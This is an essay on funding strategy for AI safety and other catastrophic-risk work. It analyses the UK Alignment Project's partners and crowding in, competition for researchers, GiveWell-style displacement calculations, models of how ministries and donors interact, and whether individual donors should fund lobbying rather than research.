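| Philanthropies, research organisations and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

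The last row combines charity and venture capital, because the project also offers private investment to start-ups. The announcements give only one funder's contribution, £5.6 million from OpenAI, so philanthropists might have provided most of the other £21.4 million or almost none of it.

The published figures imply that philanthropists added at most about £6.4 million after the launch. This is the most that could remain of the £12 million that came in between July and February after subtracting OpenAI's money, and it includes any money from Microsoft, the Australian government and the three new partners in the last row. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money brings in, on average, £2 of private research investment in the long run. Nobody can check whether the Alignment Project came close to that average without knowing how much the government put in.

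OpenAI's contribution also isn't philanthropy in the usual sense. The company sells the systems that alignment research is meant to make safe, and its vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the money complements OpenAI's internal alignment work. A company may fund research because it can use the results, or because it wants a good reputation with a government that might regulate it. Counting the £5.6 million as charitable giving drawn in by the state would therefore overstate crowding in.

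Several of the Alignment Project's partners were already funding AI safety research. Coefficient Giving credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund with supporting technical work before its own expansion in 2025, and Schmidt Sciences had made grants in the field. ARIA, a British public agency, was running a £59 million programme on safe AI, almost four times the size of the Alignment Project at its launch. Funders like these may have moved money from one safety programme to another when they joined. The project is more likely to have brought in Renaissance Philanthropy, which is better known for supporting science and mathematics, but this is a guess without knowing the amounts or earlier plans.

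Coefficient Giving is not on the list. It says it usually advises other donors on their independent giving rather than creating pooled funds, and it already has its own reviewers.

It still had some influence on the project. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, advises the project, according to the AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving says that Redwood pioneered methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their controls, and that the UK institute now works on this too. Coefficient Giving, the field's main donor, had funded this work and continued to do so when the government took it up, making its $36 million grant to Redwood for research that TNW describes as covering AI control. The argument for handing work over to the state would have made this a natural time for the donor to leave, though this is only one grant.

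In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said applications for a second round would open that summer, but the round did not open. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A foundation that had stopped funding alignment research in the spring because it thought the state had an annual programme would have stopped too early. The £120 million announced in October could pay for another round, but the Treasury mentioned only testing, research and technical standards.

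A researcher could compare how much private money the 60 winners and the 41 shortlisted projects that the institute turned down received in later years, as Andreoni, Payne and Smith did with applicants for British lottery grants. If the winners attracted more, that would be decent evidence of crowding in. A donor with few reviewers could also choose from the rejected projects, since the institute has already shortlisted them and helped the applicants improve their plans. At the average grant size, funding all 41 would cost about £18 million.

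In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic research, had tried a simpler kind of co-funding. Its $20 million programme on "safe learning-enabled systems" included money from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, the main specialist donor, was joining a general research agency, whereas the Alignment Project is run by a specialist government body and has many partners. Open Philanthropy had already funded AI safety for years, so it seems to have been using its money to interest the state in the field rather than following the state into it. The programme brought alignment-related questions to a public agency with far more academic applicants than any foundation has, but it's hard to know whether the agency would have funded similar work alone.

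### Competition for researchers

Most safety research money pays for people, and few people have the right skills. If governments and philanthropists both try to hire them, pay may rise a lot before much more research gets done. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that American federal research spending had significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

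How much of any extra spending raises pay depends on how easily new researchers can enter the field. Suppose all research money goes on pay, and a 1 per cent rise in pay brings in *e* per cent more researchers. If total spending is multiplied by *F*, pay is multiplied by *F*^(1/(1 + *e*)) and the number of researchers by *F*^(*e*/(1 + *e*)). The table shows the effect of a 50 per cent rise in spending.

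| Extra researchers for each 1% rise in pay (*e*) | Rise in pay | Rise in number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 31% | 14% |
| 1% | 22% | 22% |
| 3% | 11% | 36% |

When government money raises researchers' pay, it can crowd out private work without reducing private giving. Suppose a foundation spends £10 million a year on 100 researchers at £100,000 each. If new government money raises pay by 31 per cent, as in the second row, the foundation's £10 million pays for only 76. The crowding-out rate is zero because the foundation gives as much as before, but its money supports about a quarter less research. The same happens to the state when donors expand, and the effect may be worse if civil service rules prevent an agency from matching rival offers.

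Berger's remark that government institutes have struggled to keep staff fits this account, but he gave no figures for departures or pay. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. AI companies probably influence pay much more than the institutes and foundations do, because they hire far more people with similar skills. Goolsbee studied a period when the federal government was one of the largest buyers of research, so his estimates may be too high for AI safety. His estimates also imply that donors would do little to solve the institutes' staffing problem if they stopped hiring.

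The UK institute says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That shows it can attract good people, but not how long they stay. Institutes can also lose people for reasons that a larger salary budget wouldn't fix. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

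Donors can also increase the supply of researchers. Coefficient Giving has paid for courses run by BlueDot Impact, some of whose former students now work at the UK institute. It has also funded MATS, a research training programme, which reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them in the US government. Paying for training therefore helps the institutes to hire, even if some graduates choose nonprofits.

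The Alignment Project's grants suggest that the supply of researchers may be more flexible than "scarce" implies. Some went to established academics from other subjects, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect behaviour. Universities already pay people like them, so a grant can bring them into alignment research without bidding against Redwood or OpenAI. But the institute funded fewer than one in thirteen applications, and the number of applications is weak evidence of how many applicants could do the work well.

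### Government grants and dependence on one donor

Some people in AI safety think the field's nonprofits and academics should apply for many more government grants. One reason is the money, but they also argue that officials new to the subject will learn what a good project looks like from their first applicants. If those applicants have good government connections but know little about advanced AI, a later proposal on deceptive AI systems may look strange beside the projects officials have already approved.

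This is plausible for a general research agency, whose past awards influence what reviewers expect. It is a weaker argument for applying to the UK institute, which already employs specialists. The cost of applying also matters. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for 60 grants, or about 13 per grant. If each application took a month of work by one researcher earning £100,000 a year, applicants spent about £110,000 of staff time for each £450,000 grant. The real cost was probably lower because only 101 applicants had to write full proposals, but government applications can take much longer than a month when they require partners in several countries.

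The terms of government grants may be difficult for a small nonprofit. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, normally pays monthly in arrears and requires grantees to report on milestones, according to the institute's *Grants*. A group with no savings would struggle to pay its researchers before the government's money arrived. Core support from a foundation would solve that problem and so make the public money easier to use.

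The Challenge Fund also asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". If applicants answer honestly, the government will avoid paying for work that donors would have funded, so crowding out should be small. But the rule gives applicants a reason to apply to the government before asking a foundation, or to play down a foundation's interest. It could also cause private money to crowd out government money, because a project with a firm private offer would no longer qualify.

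More public grants could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, which wants more funders. If a grantee limits the share of its income that comes from any one funder, money from elsewhere can let it accept more from Good Ventures, but only if it has already reached that limit. Suppose a group has £1 million a year, with £800,000 from Good Ventures, and wants no more than half from one funder. An Alignment Project grant of £450,000 would lower Good Ventures' share to 55 per cent. Because that is still above the limit, the group couldn't accept more from Good Ventures without moving further from it. The government grant would make the group more independent but bring in no private money.

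Coefficient Giving also points to work that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy, and to mistakes that independent donors might avoid. It estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If that is right, the presence of a much larger donor is not enough reason for a new one to stay away. But the estimate is Coefficient Giving's own and applies to grants its staff picked, so a newcomer choosing alone might do much worse. Public money is unlikely to fill these gaps, since agencies have at least as much trouble as Good Ventures in funding politically controversial groups.

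### Money from AI company shares

Private giving to AI safety could soon grow much faster than public spending. According to TNW, Berger forecasts that wealth from AI companies will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. That figure covers all causes and would be less than a tenth of total American giving.

The forecast closely follows a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10 per cent of that a year would amount to $37 billion, and 5 per cent would amount to $18.5 billion. Ransohoff says the annual figure could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors gave faster. These projections depend on share prices that could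 fall sharply and on gifts that people intend to make but have not yet made.

If one per cent of that $40 billion went to AI safety, it would provide $400 million a year, more than four times the British and American institutes' combined planned budgets before the extra £120 million. If the UK institute's budget rises to £100 million, the new private money would still be nearly three times the two budgets combined.

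Many of the new donors would own shares in companies whose products their grantees were testing. A nonprofit that finds a serious fault in an Anthropic model could lower the value of its donor's remaining shares. Even if the donor never interferes, staff who expect to need another grant may avoid projects that carry this risk. Donors from the companies may also prefer technical research to campaigns for strict regulation, partly because they are familiar with it. Redwood could investigate OpenAI with money that came mainly from a Facebook fortune, but a group that relied on OpenAI shares would find it harder to convince outsiders that its report was independent.

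TNW warns that a fall in AI share prices would cut the money for independent scrutiny just as the need for it grew. The need would grow if a serious accident caused the fall, but it might shrink if prices fell because AI systems had turned out to be less capable than investors hoped. In either case, a foundation can limit the loss of funding by selling its AI shares early and investing the money elsewhere, although its founders may be reluctant to sell while the price is rising.

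Public money could help keep testing independent, but governments also accept help from AI companies. All four companies in the Alignment Project develop AI models or sell the computing power to run them. In October 2026 the Treasury set aside £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that, but a lab that plans its work around the credits would come to depend on the companies. A pooled fund is safer than a direct company grant if the companies have no say over which projects win. In the Alignment Project, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

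Government bodies also answer to politicians. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models in June 2026. Private evaluators can publish when a government agency can't, which gives donors a reason to keep funding them even if CAISI gets the $100 million a year that Obernolte wants.

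## How a donor can decide whether to leave, stay or co-fund

To decide whether to leave a field or stay, a donor needs to estimate what other funders would do without her grant. GiveWell has made such estimates about global health charities for years. It uses the term "funging", from "fungible", when a grant frees another funder's money for something else, and "leverage" when a grant brings another funder's money in. The same calculation works for catastrophic risks, although the numbers are harder to find.

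### Leverage and funging in global health

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the method with an invented charity that buys $5,000 worth of magic pills. The government then spends $5,000 handing them out, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. In 2011 GiveWell would have divided the total of $10,000 by 1,000 lives to get $10 a life. By 2018 it counted only the charity's $5,000 as a cost and subtracted the 250 lives from the benefit, which leaves 750 lives at $6.67 each.

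The change greatly altered the estimates for some real charities. Governments and drug companies paid about 60 per cent of the costs of one deworming charity's programmes, and GiveWell thought most of that money would otherwise have done less good, so the charity looked twice as cost-effective as when GiveWell counted everyone's costs equally. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, looked a fifth less cost-effective, because other funders would have bought some of the nets anyway.

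GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) describes a programme where grants can displace government money. The programme gives children preventive malaria drugs. If GiveWell didn't pay for it, the Global Fund, which gets most of its money from governments, or the US government's President's Malaria Initiative might. GiveWell put the chance that one of them would do so at 20 per cent in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and 65 per cent in Togo. It thought the Global Fund's money would otherwise do only 14 per cent as much good as the malaria drugs. It rated the programme about 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo.

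These figures show roughly how much of the gap comes from displacement. If both funders' money is equally valuable and neither local government would pay, a dollar keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.83 of its value in Sokoto and 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14 = 0.44 in Togo. Displacement alone would lower the rating from 30 to about 16, so other differences between the two places must explain the rest of the fall.

When a reader asked GiveWell why it had chosen 20 per cent rather than 1 or 80, its staff replied that such figures are necessarily subjective guesses. They had sometimes checked, though, how many of the programmes they had declined to fund found money elsewhere. To estimate what displaced money would achieve, they had looked at how the Global Fund reallocated unused money. A foundation could make both checks in its own field, but it would have far fewer cases to learn from.

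### The same method for a catastrophic risk grant

Suppose a foundation is considering a grant of 1 million for a project to detect unknown pathogens. It thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the state would have paid for the same project. In that case the grant frees a million of the state's money, which goes to other biosecurity work that is 0.6 times as valuable. The grant is then worth

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84

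of its face value. The first term is the 60 per cent chance that the project needed the grant. The second is the 40 per cent chance that it didn't, multiplied by the value of the work the state funds instead.

A grant can be worth much less if the state would move its own money out of the field in response. If there was a 40% chance that the state would have funded the work, and it spends the freed money on roads, which the foundation gives no weight, the grant is worth only 0.6 of its face value. In general, if *p* is the chance that the state would have paid and *v* is the relative value of what it does with the freed money, the grant is worth 1 − *p*(1 − *v*) of its face value.

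| Chance that the state would have paid | Freed money goes to work 0.6 times as valuable | Freed money goes to work 0.2 times as valuable | Freed money leaves the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Whether 0.84 is good enough depends on the foundation's next best grant. If that grant is worth 0.8 on the same scale, the foundation should fund the detection project as long as the chance that the state would have paid for it is below 50 per cent. If the state would spend that money outside the field, the limit falls to 20 per cent.

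Leverage fits into the same formula. If each unit of the grant brings in *L* units of state money on average, and that money does as much good in the project as the foundation's own, the grant is worth

1 + (*L* − *p*)(1 − *v*).

So the grant is worth more than its face value whenever it brings in more state money than it displaces, and *v* affects only how much more. In the example, a 2 per cent chance that the project leads the state to spend 20 times the grant on similar work would make *L* equal to 0.4, which exactly cancels the displacement, wherever the state's money would otherwise have gone.

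GiveWell left this kind of long-run effect out of its model in 2018 because it was too hard to quantify, and used judgement to account for it instead. In catastrophic risk work, such an effect may be the main reason to make a grant, as it was for the research behind the Nunn-Lugar Act. The chance of such an effect is also easy to overestimate, because hardly anyone can tell a 2 per cent chance from a 0.2 per cent chance. A donor should therefore calculate the grant's value without the effect first, then ask how likely the effect would have to be to change the decision.

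### When the ministry knows what the donor will do

The formula treats *p* as independent of the donor's plans. But officials can read a foundation's strategy, and a promise to stay may make them less likely to pay. Becker and Lindsay (1994), in *Does the Government Free Ride?*, raised the possibility that governments rely on private donors as donors rely on one another.

Heutel models a government that wants to maximise its citizens' wellbeing. If a citizen gives one more dollar to a cause, the government can cut her tax by a dollar and spend a dollar less on the cause, which leaves everyone as well off as before. Her gift doesn't give the government any way to improve on that outcome that it didn't already have. Private money therefore displaces public money one for one, as long as the government was already taxing her for the cause.

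A foundation that pays no tax needs a different model, but the result can be almost as bad. Suppose a ministry has a fixed budget and wants a tenth of its own and the foundation's combined money to go to pandemic prevention. If the foundation adds 10 to prevention, the ministry wants total prevention spending to rise by only 1, so it moves 9 of its own money elsewhere. Real ministries are probably much less responsive. Heutel found no clear sign of this effect among ordinary charities, and no agency seems to have replaced MacArthur's money when it stopped funding nuclear work. But Heutel notes that many people worry that large private gifts for global health, including the Gates Foundation's, led governments to spend less on it.

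If a foundation promises to leave, a ministry may take over the programme or let it close. Suppose the programme costs 10 a year, the foundation and the ministry each value it at 16, and each could otherwise spend its 10 on something worth 10. If the foundation promises to pay whatever happens, the ministry gets the programme free. If the foundation is certain to leave, the ministry will pay to keep the programme. But if the ministry values the programme at only 8, it will let the programme close.

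The foundation rarely knows which kind of ministry it faces. By staying, it gains 6 a year. By leaving, it gains 16 a year if the ministry takes over and nothing if it doesn't. It should leave only if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 37.5 per cent. (This ignores any good the ministry would do with the money it saves when the foundation stays, so the true threshold is somewhat higher.)

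A threat to leave also has to be believable. If officials expect the foundation to relent when the programme is about to close, they will wait. Sloan's usual ten-year limit was believable because it applied to most of what Sloan funded. A foundation that has always renewed its grants will be less convincing, and may have to close one programme before officials take the next deadline seriously.

### Patient and impatient funders

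Funders also disagree about when to spend. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders who care about the same cause but discount the future at different rates. Each has a fixed budget for the cause, which it can spend now or invest. The impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, while the patient one only invests. After that, the patient one pays for everything. This happens even if their discount rates differ only slightly.

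In a made-up example, an impatient funder and a patient one have equal budgets and discount rates of 5 per cent and 1 per cent a year respectively, and value grows with the logarithm of spending. By Trammell's formulas, the impatient funder would spread its money over about 36 years if both had to fix their plans at the same time. If each can watch the other and respond, the impatient funder spends everything in about 24 years, because it knows the patient one will then take over. Total spending on the cause falls by more than half on the day that happens.

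If the ministry is the impatient funder and the foundation is the patient one, the foundation may have a reason not to promise later funding, because a ministry that expects that money will spend its own sooner. Trammell also considers an impatient funder that doubts the patient one will ever contribute. With the same numbers, the impatient funder spends 5 per cent of its remaining money each year and never runs out, and the patient funder starts contributing after about 28 years.

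A donor and a government can do better by agreeing on a spending schedule. Trammell proves that any division of spending they both prefer to the outcome of acting alone can hold without a contract, provided each can see what the other spends. If one breaks the agreement, the other goes back to acting alone. This supports co-funding with published accounts. But a new government can be less patient than the one that agreed. Trammell notes that when the United States withdrew from the Paris climate agreement in 2017, it also began giving less weight to the future in its official cost-benefit analyses.

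The model fits ministries imperfectly. Most of them cannot invest this year's budget for later. They can also move money to another cause, whereas Trammell's funders must spend theirs on this one. American foundations have to pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, and Trammell finds that a small, patient funder in an impatient field would give up nearly its whole budget to avoid such a rule. A foundation with several causes can meet the rule by spending more on the others while it waits to fund this one.

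Patient funders care most about the long future, but Trammell argues that they may still be right to wait when the danger is human extinction. He reasons that both budgets will go to the cause eventually, so the funders should spend the money when it prevents the most risk. If a dollar prevents more risk today than it would if invested and spent later, both funders should want it spent today. A foundation that expects dangerous AI systems within five years therefore has little reason to save its money until the state's runs out. The case for saving is stronger for nuclear war, which may remain a danger for a century.

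### Four responses

| Response | Conditions that favour it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | The state already does most of the donor's work, its budget looks secure, and the donor has a better grant elsewhere | The agency changes the work or loses its budget after the donor has gone |
| Move to work the state won't fund | The state's reasons for not funding it will last, and someone will use the results | The work has no funding because it does little good |
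| Co-fund | The agency's contribution depends on the donor's, or it has reviewers and data that the donor lacks | The donor pays for what the agency would have funded alone |
| Leave on a dated plan with a final grant | The state will probably take over but needs time, and the work would be hard to restart | Officials expect the donor to relent, or grantees put off looking for other money |

The detection project allows a rough comparison. Keeping the grant is worth 0.84 if the state money it frees stays in the field and 0.60 if that money leaves. Suppose the best grant in another field is worth 0.80. The donor could also move within the field and give core support to a group that criticises the agency, which is worth 0.90 before adjustment. Adjusting for a 10 per cent chance that the state would have paid lowers this to 0.87 if the freed money stays in the field and 0.81 if it leaves. Core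 support is therefore the best option in both cases, but if the freed money leaves, it is worth only 0.01 more than the grant in another field, and a small error in these guesses could reverse the order.

Co-funding can beat all of these if the agency adds money because of the gift. If the agency adds 0.5 for each unit the foundation gives, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it would have paid the foundation's part itself, the grant is worth 1.04 when the state's money would otherwise have stayed in the field. If the agency adds nothing, the value falls to 0.84. GiveWell (2011) warned that once another major funder covers a large part of the costs, a donor has more reason to ask whether that funder would have covered all of them. Before promising anything, a foundation can ask the agency how large the fund will be without the foundation's money.

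Leaving on an announced date makes sense when the notice changes what the ministry does. If the foundation stays for all ten years in the programme that costs 10 a year and is worth 16, it gains 60. If it leaves at once and there is a 30 per cent chance that the ministry takes over, it gains 48 on average. Two years' notice might let the ministry put the programme in its next budget, raising the chance to 60 per cent. The foundation would then gain 12 in the first two years and an average of about 77 over the other eight, or 89 in total. If the chance stays at 30 per cent despite the notice, the total is only about 50, and the foundation would have done better to stay.

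The final grant should usually be core support, since grantees can't know in advance which costs the state will refuse to pay. It also has to last until government funding can start. If an agency needs 18 months to approve a new programme, a one-year grant leaves the staff without pay for six months, and the best of them will probably be the first to find other jobs.

### Should individual donors move to lobbying?

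Individuals can fund some things that both governments and large foundations avoid. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges them to move their money from research charities to lobbying groups. This is a version of the second response, except that the gap it identifies is mainly one left by private funders.

The argument relies on American tax law. Research groups are usually 501(c)(3) charities, which can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct their gifts. Individuals can give to such groups without the restrictions that foundations and most donor-advised funds face. Foundations can give only for some purposes and under burdensome rules, and most donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which people recommend grants) can give them little support.

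The post says single research and training groups received tens of millions of dollars in grants in 2025, such as nearly $40 million for MATS. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying, while the post says the AI industry spent over $100 million. It also argues that companies may ignore safety research unless a law makes them use it.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The industry figure appears to cover all federal lobbying by eleven big technology companies, including on subjects unrelated to AI. The safety figure covers a single group and leaves out Anthropic's gift to Public First Action. Even so, lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first nine months of 2025, so the industry has far more money.

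A donor who gives to a lobbying group instead of a charity also loses the tax deduction. By the post's calculation, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity pays $658,750 after the deduction. The same money would give a lobbying group only $658,750, so each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the gift to charity.

That hurdle is lower if someone else was more likely to fund the research than the lobbying. Suppose the chance was 40 per cent for the research and 5 per cent for the lobbying. If the other funder spends the money freed by the donor's gift on work 0.6 times as valuable, lobbying has to do about 1.3 times as much good per dollar as research. If that money leaves the field, lobbying has to do only about as much good. The first case seems more realistic, because the other funder would often be Coefficient Giving, which would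 probably spend the money on AI safety anyway. The calculation omits gifts of shares, which the post excludes because of capital gains tax, but many of the new donors from AI companies will have shares to give.

Commenters on the post disputed where the shortage is. Michael said that advocacy charities with 501(c)(3) status are also short of money, because most big funders dislike campaigns about extinction from AI. If he is right, a donor could fund advocacy and keep the tax deduction. He added that lobbying is too opaque to tell easily who does it well. Oscar pointed out that Coefficient Giving had made more policy grants in 2025 than the three the post counted. The author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a poor way to count them, but thought the grants Oscar named had all gone to 501(c)(3) charities.

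Groups may also be short of money because funders doubt them. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post on the closure of the Center for AI Policy, attributes the closure partly to the lobbying group's own mistakes, such as poor hiring, and partly to funders who set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy. Those funders may simply have noticed the mistakes. A further problem with Public First Action, which the 2026 post recommends, is that it hides its donors. Other AI groups do too, but Transformer reported that only this one had so far passed money to election campaign committees.

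The case for funding lobbying is strongest for an individual who has cash to give, can judge political work and would otherwise support a research group that large funders already like. It is much weaker for someone who would choose lobbyists based on their websites.

### What to look up first

| What to look up | Where to find it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance share | Individual budget lines and lists of past awards | How much of the donor's work the state already does |
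| Durability of the appropriation | Spending laws, multi-year plans and the positions of opposition parties | Whether to leave at once or by stages |
| Grantees' core support | Accounts, reserves and the terms of their other grants | The size and form of a final grant |
| Shortlisted projects left unfunded | The agency or the applicants, with their permission | How much good work the donor could still fund |

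A budget can be less secure than it looks. If an appropriation has an 80 per cent chance of renewal each year, it has only a 51 per cent chance of surviving three renewals. At 95 per cent a year, the chance is 86 per cent. A donor should also check whether the legislature has approved the money that the agency has announced.

Because project grants cover only part of a group's permanent costs, a donor can't tell much from its total income about how it would cope if she left. She should ask how many months it could keep its permanent staff without her money.

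A private grant to a shortlisted project that the state turned down is unlikely to displace public money, unless another round is coming. Other private donors might still fund the project. If 12 of the 41 shortlisted projects that the Alignment Project turned down found money elsewhere within a year, that would suggest that such a project has about a 30 per cent chance of doing so, plus or minus roughly 14 percentage points. A foundation can estimate how often the state would fund a project if it didn't by counting how many of its own rejected applicants later won public money for the same work. Those applicants were presumably weaker than the projects it funded, so the count will probably understate how often the state would have paid for its grantees.
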